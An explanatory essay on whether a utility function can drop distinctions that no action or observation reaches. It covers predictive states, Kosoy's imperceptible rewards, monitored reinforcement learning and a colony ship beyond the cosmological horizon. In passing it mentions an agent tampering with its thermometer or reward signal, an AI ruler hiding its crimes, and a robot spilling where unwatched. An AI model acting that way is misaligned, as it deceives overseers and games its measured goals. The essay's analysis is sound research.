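# Can a utility function safely ignore differences that no action can affect?

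## The argument that unaffectable differences do not matter to choice

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that an agent (such as a person, company or computer program) prefers options with a higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe preferences, and designers of artificial agents use them to state goals. The definition leaves open how finely to divide the outcomes. Two outcomes might differ in somebody's income, in the number of people alive a thousand years ago, or in the position of one grain of sand on a planet that nobody will visit. For each such distinction, a utility function may give the two outcomes different numbers or the same one.

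A distinction is unobservable if it makes no difference to anything the agent will later perceive, whatever the agent does. It is unaffectable if no available action can causally change its probability. Deleting a distinction with both properties from a utility function seems harmless, because a difference that an agent can neither see nor influence should never change what it chooses. The distinction should be decision-idle, meaning that adding it to the utility function or removing it does not change how any available options rank. A very short proof supports this claim, but real decisions can violate its premises.

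### Why anyone would delete distinctions

An agent chooses actions using a world model, which describes the possible states, how actions change them and what the agent would perceive in each. Its utility function usually refers to things in that model, and a better model may not contain them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this problem an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. His example is an agent that uses a classical physics model and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may not refer to atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, it has to restate its utility function before it can plan.

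One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility over percepts alone, since the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in its surroundings, for which the reward signal is only a proxy, and the agent may learn to manipulate the system that produces the signal. For example, an agent rewarded for a high thermometer reading could hold a match to the thermometer instead of heating the room.

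Predictive states offer a middle course. A predictive state is a class of situations that give the same probabilities for all future observations under every course of action. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use them in a study of how to build cheap simulated worlds for testing AI systems. Take two histories, h and h′, each a complete record of the agent's past actions and observations. The two are equivalent when

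P(future observations | h, future actions) = P(future observations | h′, future actions)

for every finite sequence of future actions and every finite sequence of observations. Each class of equivalent histories is one predictive state. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes the same comparison as a set of tests. A test fixes a string of future actions and asks how probable a string of observations would be, and two histories fall into one state when no test separates them.

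A small example shows how much the construction discards. A box has a button and a lamp that the agent can see. At each step the agent can press the button, which switches the lamp on or off, or wait. A hidden counter records the number of presses, and a coin is sealed in the base, either heads or tails. If the lamp is off at first, it is on after one press and also after three. Those two histories differ, but any plan of pressing and waiting will produce the same sequence of lights from then on, so they belong to one predictive state. The box has just two such states, lamp on and lamp off, and neither includes the count or the coin.

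Merging states any further would lose predictions. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) built a machine, the ε-transducer, whose memory consists of exactly these states, and proved several theorems about its optimality. Rosas and colleagues extended the result, showing that if you start with any world model that uses only past information and merge the states that behave alike, you get the ε-transducer.

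Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) recommends attaching an agent's reward to such states, which it calls "instrumental states". The hidden states of an ordinary world model are abstract labels, and a utility function over labels has no meaning in a model with different labels. States that consist of observable consequences carry over to every model of the same interaction, so no ontological crisis arises. In the essay's example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates money to save somebody in Africa from malaria and will probably never see the result. The result still counts as observable because somebody could check whether the people exist and how they are doing. The condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster would not count if neither it nor the monster's existence made any difference to how the world behaved.

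Like predictive states, the hidden variables described in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) are a candidate for concepts that survive a change of model. Once the value of such a variable is known, separate parts of the observable world are independent of one another, and each part alone is enough to determine that value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example.

### Expected utility and causal decision theory

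Judging whether a difference can safely be deleted from a utility function requires a rule for making choices based on utilities. The standard rule is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing means to given ends. It uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each consequence, and a probability function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible state of the world. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by the probability of that consequence. Under this theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility.

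Brodu (2011), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, gives the example of deciding whether to leave equipment outdoors. Leaving it out is worth 1 if the sun shines and −2 if it rains, because rain damages it. Keeping it inside is worth 0 if it rains and −1 if the sun shines, for the missed opportunity. With an 80% chance of sun, leaving it out has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, and keeping it in has −0.8. With a 40% chance of sun, leaving it out has −0.8 and keeping it in has −0.4, so the equipment should stay indoors. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance of sun is 50%.

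In that example the weather is equally likely to be good whatever one does with the equipment. Often, though, the probabilities depend on the option, and decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence counts. Causal decision theory is the view that options should be ranked by what they would bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it takes the dependence of probabilities on options "to be causal rather than merely evidential". For example, a cough is evidence of illness, but stifling it does not cure the illness, so a person deciding whether to stifle a cough should give the illness the same probability either way.

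Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal rule as a formula:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

Here A is an act, and the sum runs over "dependency hypotheses" K. Each hypothesis is a maximally complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what the agent does. P(K) is not conditional on the act. K already includes whatever causal influence the act has, and the act cannot change which K is true.

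### The constant-shift proof

Suppose an agent has a utility function u(a, s), where a is an act and s is a state whose probability P(s) is the same under every act. Now add a second term g(s), which depends on the state alone. It can be any amount, positive or negative, provided that its average is finite. The expected utility of an act a becomes

Σ P(s) · [u(a, s) + g(s)] = Σ P(s) · u(a, s) + Σ P(s) · g(s)

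The last sum does not contain a, so it adds the same constant to every act's expected utility. The differences in expected utility between acts therefore stay the same, and so does the ranking.

Take two acts and two equally likely states, and let g add 50 to the second state.

| | First state | Second state | Average | Second state with 50 added | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 54 | 32 |
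| Act B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 57 | 31.5 |

Act A leads by 0.5 both before and after the addition, and a bonus of 50 million would leave the same gap. The second state is now far better than the first, which gives reason for hope or regret, but neither act helps bring it about.

The proof justifies ignoring only the extra 50 in the table. The two states still affect the choice through the original numbers, 10 against 4 and 6 against 7. The agent can ignore the distinction between the states only if it enters the utility function through g alone. The function must then have the form v(a, t) + g(s), where t covers everything other than s, and the agent can drop s and keep v. The two terms need not be statistically independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

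When g is large, the probabilities of the states must be exactly or almost exactly the same under every act. Suppose act B raises the probability of the second state from 50% to 51%. With the original numbers, B's expected utility becomes 6.51, still below A's 7. With the extra 50 added, B's expected utility is 0.49 × 6 + 0.51 × 57 = 32.01, just above A's 32, so a change of one percentage point reverses the choice. Anyone who deletes a distinction because actions barely affect it is therefore assuming that little is at stake in it.

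### What deletion has in its favour

Deleting unaffectable differences from a utility function can be defended even if people are able to care about undetectable things. In a comment on Katja Grace's short post *Normative reductionism* (2019), Dagon defended two claims, the weaker being that preferences about things with no perceptible existence are common, and harmless but silly. The constant-shift proof supports "harmless", at least for things that no action can affect. An agent whose utility function includes a term for such things behaves exactly like an agent without that term, so there is no need to argue the agent out of it and no harm in removing it.

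Dagon's stronger claim was that without a perceptible difference "your utility cannot be different". Two other commenters, gjm and Lukas Finnveden, objected that this changes the meaning of the word. They are right that a utility function usually ranks states of the world, and an agent can rank two states differently even if it could never tell them apart. If utility were defined over experiences, deletion would need no proof. Since it is defined over states of the world, the case for deletion has to rest on the claim that choices stay the same.

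A smaller utility function also saves work. Ten yes-or-no distinctions multiply the number of possible outcomes by 1,024, and an agent that scores outcomes one at a time must assign a number to each. Even a utility function that handles each distinction in a separate term requires the agent to hold beliefs about all of them. Rosas and colleagues make a similar point about simulated test worlds. Testing a simple robot in a simulation of the whole planet's quantum dynamics would be infeasible, and most of the computation would be pointless. They draw on the philosophers' brain in a vat, which receives plausible signals from a computer and may have no way to tell that it has lost its body. For the robot, a simulation that reproduces the relation between its actions and its observations is equivalent to the real planet.

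That reasoning applies only partly to utility functions. It shows that an agent will act the same way in two worlds that look the same to it, but not that it will act the same way after someone removes a term from its goals. A robot may act on beliefs about what happens beyond its sensors, and it would still have those beliefs in a vat.

### Decisional states

Predictive states keep every difference that could show up in an observation, and many of these are idle too, so Brodu merges the states further. He starts with what he calls causal states, the version of predictive states for a process that an observer watches and predicts. A utility function scores each pair of a prediction and an actual result, as in the equipment example. Two causal states belong to the same "decisional state" when they have the same best predictions and the same highest expected utility.

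Suppose one cloud pattern means an 80% chance of sun and a 20% chance of rain, while another means an 80% chance of sun and a 20% chance of snow. These are different causal states because they lead to different forecasts. If snow damages the equipment exactly as rain does, the best action under both patterns is to leave the equipment out, with an expected utility of 0.4, so they form one decisional state. A pattern with a 90% chance of sun has the same best action but an expected utility of 0.7, so it belongs to a different decisional state.

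Brodu counts two utility functions as equivalent if they group the causal states identically, with the same expected values and the same best predictions. This is stricter than requiring only that they lead to the same decisions. If the owner of the equipment gets a bonus of 50 whenever the sun shines, whatever the forecast, the bonus adds 40 to the expected value of every option when the chance of sun is 80%, and 45 when it is 90%. Every expected value changes, but no decision does. For such cases, Brodu mentions a looser relation that preserves only the best predictions, which is the relation the constant-shift proof establishes.

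He also concludes that causal states are "the finest scale at which we can meaningfully associate a utility function". This is true by construction in his framework, because his utility functions take only predictions and observable results as inputs. It therefore gives an agent who cares about the coin in the base of the box no reason to stop caring about it. He also states that the framework assumes a decision does not modify the system, which is true of forecasting the weather but not of a doctor monitoring a patient to decide whether to give a drug.

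### Five premises

The proof starts from distinctions that no action can affect. The practical proposal, to restate utility in terms of predictive states, removes distinctions that the agent cannot observe. Getting from one to the other, and from a single formula to a rule for all choices, takes five premises:

1. What the agent cannot observe, it cannot affect.
2. Utility is additive in the distinction: its value is a separate term in a sum.
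3. Choosing an option is not evidence about the distinction.
4. The agent judges its options from the information it has now.
5. The options and the world model stay fixed.

Eight cases test these premises, and four of them concern the link between observing and affecting: a pair of environments that look identical but reward opposite actions, a colony ship that leaves the observable universe, an original that somebody destroys after making a perfect copy, and the events that follow an agent's own destruction. The box already gives reason to doubt this link. If the lamp starts off, an agent that presses twice and an agent that waits twice both end with the lamp off and face the same future observations, but the hidden counter has gone up by two in the first case and not at all in the second. The agent cannot observe the counter but fully controls it. In a similar example from the discussion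 of Grace's post, a commenter named Gurkenglas imagined an artificial ruler that covers up its past crimes, on the reasoning that they can no longer harm its citizens' utility once the evidence has gone. Another commenter, Dagon, accepted the reasoning. But the ruler still decides whether its citizens go on to believe something false, and a third commenter, Charlie Steiner, replied that he would prefer not to be lied to even if he would never find out.

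Additive utility is a substantive view about value. Grace calls the thesis that the value of a world history equals the value of its parts normative reductionism. If the thesis is true and two histories differ only between two dates, one can compare them without knowing what happened at any other time. A commenter on her post answered that the enjoyability of a book is not the sum of the enjoyabilities of its pages. In *Value Holism*, Chappell notes that utilitarians have traditionally summed the value of individual lives, and he defends the opposing view that the value of adding another life depends on what other lives already exist. The proof fails if the value of one part depends on the others in this way. If the second state in the example of acts A and B tripled whatever the agent achieves in it, instead of adding 50, A would average (10 + 12) / 2 = 11 and B would average (6 + 21) /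 2 = 13.5. B would then be the better choice instead of A, even though the probabilities are still 50% each and no act affects them. Past populations provide the test case because nobody can now change them.

Causal decision theory guarantees the premise about evidence by definition, since it ignores what a choice merely indicates. Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good the news of choosing them would be, so it does not guarantee the premise. Suppose again that the second state carries the extra 50, and that agents who choose B are in that state 51% of the time, although choosing B does not cause it. The calculation is the same as before, 32.01 for B against 32, so an evidential decision theorist picks B. The test case for this premise is a group of distant agents who reason alike, so that each one's choice is evidence of what the others will do.

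The proof uses the probabilities the agent holds when it chooses. If the agent has already learned that the coin landed heads, tails has probability zero, and whatever would have followed from tails contributes nothing to the sum. Updateless decision theory rejects this way of scoring options. Under this theory, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations. A policy is a plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation. A possibility that the agent has since ruled out can therefore still affect what it does. In the test case, the agent is asked to pay money for the sake of such a possibility.

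Finally, whether a distinction is idle depends on the available options. If somebody later adds a lever that turns over the coin in the box, an agent that has deleted the coin from its utility function has no basis for deciding whether to pull it. Brodu's framework has a similar problem even without a new lever. Causal states have the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the next one, but decisional states lack this property. Two situations can call for the same decision today but make different decisions likely tomorrow, and an observer who has recorded only the decisional state cannot tell them apart.

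## Two environments that look identical but reward opposite actions

The first example in Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is a counterexample to the claim that an agent cannot affect what it cannot observe, and it is small enough to work out by hand. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and it normally receives the reward as a number after each action. Kosoy instead lets the reward depend on the hidden state of the world, and the agent may never learn how much it has collected.

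In each round of the example, the agent picks Left or Right. One action puts the world in a good state, worth 1, and the other puts it in a bad state, worth 0. The agent knows these values but not which action leads to which state. Under one hypothesis Left always produces the good state, and under the other Right does. Only one observation is possible, so the agent can't learn which hypothesis is true, even after a million rounds. It can switch actions at any time, so no single mistake is irreversible.

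Let p be the probability the agent gives to Left being the good action. Then Left is worth p per round and Right is worth 1 − p.

| | If Left is good | If Right is good | Expected value at p = 0.5 | Expected value at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At p = 0.7 the agent should choose Left, and the only reason is a difference it will never observe. Under either hypothesis, the agent fully controls whether the state is good or bad, so the first premise of the argument for deletion fails.

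Restating the utility function in terms of predictive states would remove that reason. Only one observation is possible in the example, so every history gives the same forecast. There is therefore only one predictive state, and any utility function over it is constant. An agent with a constant utility function might toss a coin on each round, which is worth 0.5 to someone who believes p = 0.7. It could also settle on Right out of habit, which is worth 0.3 under the same belief, and it would never observe the difference.

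A less abstract version involves a mouse in a vault that nobody will ever open and that lets out no sound or heat. A switch outside the vault sends in food if set to the correct position. The electrician remembers that position as Left, and her memory is right 70% of the time. Somebody who cares about the mouse should set the switch to Left.

### Idleness by symmetry

At p = 0.5 the two actions tie, so the distinction between the good and the bad state is decision-idle. The reason differs from the one in the constant-shift proof, where no act influenced the state. Here the act fully determines the state under each hypothesis, but the two hypotheses give it opposite effects, which cancel when the agent averages over them.

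Left and Right tie only when p is exactly 0.5. The gap between them is 2p − 1, which is only 0.02 at p = 0.51. If the good state were worth 1,000 instead of 1, that gap would be 20, and the agent should give up 19 units of visible utility to choose Left. The tie also depends on which actions are available. At p = 0.5, a third action that led to the good state with probability 0.6 under both hypotheses would beat Left and Right, but an agent that had deleted the distinction between the states would see no advantage in that action.

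Even when no test is possible, p need not be 0.5, because a probability can rest on what the agent knows about similar things. The electrician's memory is evidence because people have checked other electricians' memories against other switches. A defender of deletion could object that every untestable hypothesis has an equally good opposite, so p must always be 0.5. That may be right about a switch whose wiring is a complete mystery, but it does not follow from untestability alone.

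### Averaging out the hidden state

There is a more sophisticated way to get hidden states out of a utility function, and it never changes a choice. John Wentworth, one of the authors of *Natural Latents*, gave a short derivation. Divide the variables in a world model into observations O, actions A and latent variables, and let u(X) be a utility function over all of them. At the moment of choice the agent has seen some observations, o, and is considering an action, a. It maximises

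E[u(X) | o, do(a)]

where E stands for an expected value and do(a) means that the agent sets the action itself. An overall average equals the average of the averages within each case, so the agent can work in two stages. It first averages over the latent variables for each complete record of observations and actions:

u′(O, A) = E[u(X) | O, A]

It then averages u′ over the observations that it has not yet made:

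E[u(X) | o, do(a)] = E[u′(O, A) | o, do(a)]

The two sides are equal for every action, so an agent that maximises u′ acts exactly as one that maximises u would. Therefore, nobody could tell from behaviour alone whether an agent cares about hidden things or only about its own observations and actions.

Kosoy does the same thing round by round. Her "perceived effective reward" replaces each hidden reward with its expected value given the history so far, and she shows that this doesn't change any policy's expected total reward.

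The latent variables no longer appear in the formula, but the distinction between the good and the bad state still affects u′. In the example, u′ is 0.7 for Left and 0.3 for Right, which are the agent's probabilities that each action leads to the good state. The observation is the same in both cases, so the difference in u′ depends only on the action and amounts to a preference for pressing Left. A utility function over predictive states cannot contain this preference, because pressing Left and pressing Right lead to the same predictive state.

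u′ depends on what the agent did as well as what it saw, so it is also not a utility function over percepts. In de Blanc's example of the match and the thermometer, suppose u is 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is not. A high reading after an hour of heating might make it 95% likely that the room is warm, so u′ is 0.95 for that record. The same reading after the agent has lit a match under the thermometer might leave the probability at 10%, so u′ is 0.1 and the agent gains nothing by using the match.

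The essay *Locality of goals* ranks goals by how far from a system one must look to check them. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is a very local goal, keeping the room at 23 °C is less local, and preventing every death from cancer is much less so. One commenter objected that there are no goals about the environment, only goals about a system's inputs, outputs and internal state. Wentworth's derivation supports the objection as a claim about behaviour. But writing down the averaged version of the cancer goal would require the agent's beliefs about how every possible record of its life bears on deaths it never witnesses. If the agent revised those beliefs, it would have to compute u′ again from u.

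Engineers who use the averaged form keep the beliefs in plain view. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a language model in conversation with a user. The system receives text and clicks, while what matters includes the user's goals, beliefs and mood, which it cannot access. The expected reward of an action a is

r_b(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a)

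where b(s) is the probability that the system gives to the hidden state s. Two conversations can end with the same message from the user and still leave different beliefs b, and therefore different expected rewards for the same reply. A system that treated the message as the whole state would miss the difference.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying competence. It takes a theorem about agents that can achieve many different goals and extends it to partially observed environments. The goals still concern the underlying states, such as eventually reaching a particular one, and an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. In one of the paper's environments, the agent cannot see whether its action worked. To do well at such goals, it needs the probabilities that connect actions to hidden states,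 and u′ contains those probabilities.

### What averaging does to regret

Averaging preserves the agent's choices but not its regret, a standard measure of how much an agent has left to learn. Bayesian regret is the expected gap between what the agent earns and what it would earn if it had known the true environment from the start. In the example, an agent that knew which action was good would earn 1 per round. At p = 0.5, an agent that doesn't know earns one half on average, so its regret is one half per round. That regret never shrinks because the agent cannot learn which action is good.

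Kosoy gives the totals with a discount factor γ, which makes a reward n rounds away count γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. The world begins in a neutral state worth ½, so

- the agent that has to guess expects ½ · 1/(1 − γ)
- the agent that knows the environment expects ½ + γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 these come to 5 and 9.5, a regret of 4.5.

If we replace the hidden reward with its average, every round is worth exactly one half, whatever the agent does. The agent's total of 5 is therefore the best possible, and its regret is zero. At p = 0.7, regret likewise falls from 0.3 per round to zero. This is because the comparison has changed. The informed agent still knows how observations depend on actions, but it has to calculate the reward as though it did not know which hypothesis was true. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so its knowledge no longer gives it an advantage.

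Before averaging, regret measured how much the mouse's owner would gain by knowing the hidden fact. At p = 0.5, she would feed the mouse half the time, but could feed it all the time if somebody showed her the wiring. After averaging, her ignorance appears to make no difference. Kosoy concludes that an analysis of learning has to deal with the hidden reward itself. She also objects on practical grounds that the averaged reward is a more complicated function than the original and may take much more computation to use.

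### Instrumental states and the case for discarding

The example shows that a hidden difference can decide a choice, but Kosoy treats this as a flaw to be designed out. She objects that the reward is "not only imperceptible but entirely unobservable", because no experiment could reveal whether it was 0 or 1 on any round. She compares such a reward to concern for the Flying Spaghetti Monster and proposes using instrumental states, her form of predictive states, to fix the problem.

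She builds these states step by step. A zero-step instrumental state is a single point, since it predicts nothing. An n-step state gives the probability of each observation after each action, and the (n − 1)-step state that follows each observation. As n grows without limit, the state becomes a complete forecast for every policy.

A reward function on these states has to be continuous and affine. Continuity means that what happens after some sufficiently late step can change the reward by only a tiny amount. Affine means that the reward respects mixtures:

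R(q · θ + (1 − q) · θ′) = q · R(θ) + (1 − q) · R(θ′)

Here θ and θ′ are instrumental states and q is a probability. The agent cannot distinguish a mixture of two states from a lottery that puts it in one or the other, and in expected utility theory the value of a lottery is the average value of its prizes. If the mixture had some other value, the reward would again depend on something that no experiment could detect.

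The requirement rules out some perfectly intelligible preferences. Imageine a device with two buttons that works only once, where each button would show either a green or a red light. Its one-step state is a point in a square whose axes are the two buttons' probabilities of showing green. In one kind of device, the buttons always match, and are equally likely to be both green or both red. In another, exactly one button is green, and it is equally likely to be either one. Each button has a 50% chance of showing green in both kinds, and nobody can press both buttons. Both kinds are therefore at the centre of the square, and an affine reward function must give them the same value, so it cannot express a preference for devices with matching buttons.

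In exchange, every reward that remains can be tested. Kosoy's Theorem 1 is about experiments that are certain to end eventually, in any environment, and that finish with a score based on what the agent did and saw. If the scores are bounded, the expected score is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 equals the expected score of some such experiment with scores between −2 and 2. For example, if the reward for the two-button device is the average of the two probabilities of green, the agent can toss a coin to choose a button and score 1 for green and 0 for red.

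The theorem guarantees that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but a single run may be far off. A score of 2 or −2 is not even a possible reward. The estimate is also for the state where the experiment began, and the experiment may destroy that state.

Kosoy's closed box example shows how much hidden reward this permits. Clippy, an agent that wants paperclips, pulls levers on the outside of a box to control machinery that shapes scrap metal inside, while mice run about and cause havoc. Sounds from the box give hints about the result. Clippy can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins whatever it has shaped. To have paperclips, Clippy must keep the shutter closed nearly all the time, so it will almost never see them. The paperclips still count as instrumental rewards because Clippy can look. The mouse would count too if its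 vault had a shutter. The two hypotheses about the switch would then predict different sights, and the fed mouse and the hungry one would belong to different instrumental states even while the shutter stayed closed.

An agent can also see every state and still need an experiment to discover what the states are worth. Kosoy describes a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball and bin but does not know which metal is heavier, so it cannot tell whether it is sorting correctly until it does an experiment. She proves a bound on regret for problems of this sort. If the experiments have a bounded expected length, average regret per round goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. In the example with Left and Right, average regret stays at one half.

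This is a strong argument for a designer who wants a guarantee that an agent will learn its task, but a weaker argument that the discarded rewards do not matter. Like the monster, the good and bad states are unobservable, but the comparison omits that the agent controls which of them occurs. If Alice cared about the monster and thought it 70% likely that her donation fed it, its invisibility would give her no reason to keep the money. Kosoy does not claim otherwise, and when she discusses an agent's death, she considers allowing unobservable rewards again and giving up the guarantee of learning.

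Averaging out does not bring the deleted rewards back into her framework, because u′ depends on the history of actions. She calls rewards that depend on both the history and the instrumental state "semi-instrumental". An agent may have to remember everything it has done to estimate one. These rewards also don't explain much, because any policy, even a foolish one, is the best policy under some semi-instrumental reward.

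### Rewards that count when nobody sees them

Other researchers have kept unseen rewards in the problem and asked how an agent should handle them. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, the agent sees the current state, acts and receives a reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The environment produces a reward after every action, and the agent's goal is to maximise the total, including the rewards it doesn't see. Using the monitor can also incur a negative reward.

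Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets negative feedback if it spills water while its owner is at home. If she is out and the floor dries before she returns, the robot gets no feedback, though the spill was still bad. They argue that the robot should not take her silence to mean she does not mind, or learn to spill water where she will not notice.

In a small example environment, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between B and C earns +1 one way and −1 the other, for a total of 0. A round trip between A and B earns +2 one way and −10 the other, for a total of −8. The agent may ask to see its reward on any move, and asking doesn't reduce the reward. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it can ask only on the move worth +2 and believe that the round trip between A and B earned 2 instead of −8.

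Parisi and colleagues found the same failure in experiments on a nine-cell grid, where the goal was worth 1, penalty cells were worth −10, and asking to see a reward subtracted 0.2. Agents that counted unseen rewards as zero walked over the penalty cells without asking to see the result. Agents that discarded every unseen reward from their training data never learned to act unmonitored and lost 0.2 on every move. The successful agents learned a model of the reward from monitored moves and used its predictions on unmonitored ones. They reached the goal, avoided the penalty cells and stopped asking to see rewards. The researchers proved that this method finds an optimal policy if the agent can keep visiting every situation, the monitor never shows a false reward, and each reward is visible in at least some circumstances.

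An agent may have to act deliberately to learn what its rewards are. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent sees the value of coins only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An agent that follows the common strategy of optimism assumes that anything untried is excellent. It therefore gives a small coin and a large coin the same high value, takes the small one because it is closer, and never presses the button. Seeing a reward can also help an agent choose its next action. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) studies agents with several objectives, whose best next step depends on what they have already obtained. In one example, the best policy is to look at the first reward and pick the next action accordingly, which achieves a utility of 4 every time. An agent that will not see its rewards after deployment cannot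 follow that policy, so a different one is best for it.

In these cases, as with Clippy's box, a test exists somewhere. Parisi and colleagues also classify cases where no test exists. Two problems are indistinguishable if every policy produces the same visible results with the same probabilities in both. A problem is solvable if one policy is optimal for every problem indistinguishable from it. A problem is "hopeless" if the visible results don't rule out any reward function, as happens when the monitor never shows anything. Kosoy's example translates directly into a hopeless problem with one visible state, two actions and rewards that always stay hidden.

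For problems that are unsolvable but not hopeless, they suggest choosing the policy with the best worst case. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) turned this into an algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which is either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. After enough attempts, the agent assumes the left holds a snake and goes for the gold. They proved a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs to get close to the best worst-case policy, even when some rewards are never observable.

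Assuming the worst keeps unseen rewards in the utility function but ignores the agent's beliefs about them. In Left and Right, an agent that considers only Kosoy's two hypotheses gets its best guarantee by tossing a coin, which earns 0.5 on average whichever is true. An agent with p = 0.7 gives up an expected 0.2 per round by doing this. If the agent instead gives every unobservable reward its lowest possible value, as Kazemipour and colleagues do, both actions are worth 0 and it has no reason to prefer either. Assuming the worst makes sense for an agent that has no idea what p should be, but the owner of the mouse has some idea and should use it.

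An agent can get such an idea by generalising from rewards it has seen. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained neural networks to water eight plants on a grid of a hundred cells. The reward was 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor or requesting to see the reward. The environment has more than 10¹⁸ states, so no agent could see the reward in each. A network that predicted rewards soon stopped requesting to see them and watered the plants well. Agents that counted unseen rewards as zero made the request on every step, and agents that ignored unseen rewards made it whenever they watered.

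In their 2026 version, Mohammedalamen and Bowling report nearly optimal behaviour even in environments that are formally unsolvable because some rewards never become visible. The formal classification treats each situation as unrelated to every other, while the network predicts similar rewards for similar situations. The agent cannot check those predictions in the unmonitored places, and agents sometimes extrapolated rewards to situations where they did not hold. As a safeguard, the researchers trained many reward models, sampled N of them at a time and improved the policy against the k that gave the worst results. A small k makes the agent cautious, while k = N gives every sampled model equal weight, as an expected-utility maximiser would if it considered them equally probable.

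## Sending a colony ship beyond the cosmological horizon

Kosoy's example with Left and Right assumes that the hidden state is unobservable. The expansion of the universe could produce the same situation on a very large scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, ends his essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) with such a case. Somebody launches a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a faraway supercluster, a vast group of galaxies. By the time the passengers arrive and set up a colony, space is expanding too quickly for any message to get back. Yudkowsky asks whether the launch would be worth the effort for the sake of the people who would live happily there.

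The sender can cause the colony to exist but can never find out whether it does. This is a counterexample to the premise that an agent cannot affect what it cannot observe, and it is harder to dismiss than Left and Right. Kosoy objected to the reward in her example because no experiment could provide evidence about it. But the sender can get evidence about the colony by testing the engines, inspecting the ship and studying how colonies fare closer to home.

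### How a one-way trip is possible

The future light cone of an event contains every place and time that a signal from the event could reach without travelling faster than light. The colony is in the future light cone of the launch, since the ship makes the journey. But as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, no later moment of the sender's life is in the future light cone of the colony. Another commenter doubted that a ship slower than light could leave Earth's light cone. He was right that the ship stays inside the future light cone of its own launch, but it does leave the region from which a signal can still get home.

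Because the universe is expanding, a reply may never arrive. The distances between groups of galaxies are growing at an accelerating rate, so a signal passes galaxies more and more slowly as it travels. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025), in *Cosmological horizons*, get 16.59 billion using slightly different measurements. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon, though they usually define it as the distance beyond which nothing happening now will ever be visible from Earth.

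Light that leaves Earth today can only ever cover 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. Suppose the ship travels at almost the speed of light to a galaxy that is now 12 billion light years away. When it arrives, light can cover only another 4.5 billion, but a message home has to cover 12 billion, so it will never reach Earth.

The farthest point from which a ship or its signals could return is therefore half the limit, about 8.25 billion light years. Ord writes that going farther would mean "eternal isolation" from Earth. By his estimate, a launch today could reach about 20 billion galaxies, but people on Earth could hear back from only about 2 billion of them.

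The region that a ship can reach but cannot send word home from is smaller for slower ships. At a constant half of the speed of light, a ship could travel up to 8.25 billion light years away, but could send word home only from within 5.5 billion light years.

The sender would not see the ship cross the point of no return. Ord explains that a galaxy passing out of reach appears to slow down, fade and redden, and that its last visible moment never quite arrives. A departing ship would look the same. The ship would take more than eight billion years to get that far, so the sender would need to be an institution that lasts that long.

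### The ship and the decoy

Suppose that sending a real ship reduces utility by 5 and has a 0.1 chance of founding a colony worth 1,000. A contractor also offers an unmanned decoy that reduces utility by 4. The decoy looks the same from Earth and sends the same messages, but it breaks down after crossing the point of no return. If the real ship fails, it also fails only after crossing. The sender will therefore observe the same things later in both cases, except that the decoy saves 1 unit of utility.

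| | Cost | Expected value of the colony | Total if the colony counts | Total if only later observations count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ship | 5 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Decoy | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A utility function defined on later observations ranks the decoy higher, while one that counts the colony ranks the real ship higher by 99. The exact numbers matter little because the extra cost is only 1. The real ship is better if its chance of success is above 0.001, or if the chance is 0.1 and the colony is worth more than 10.

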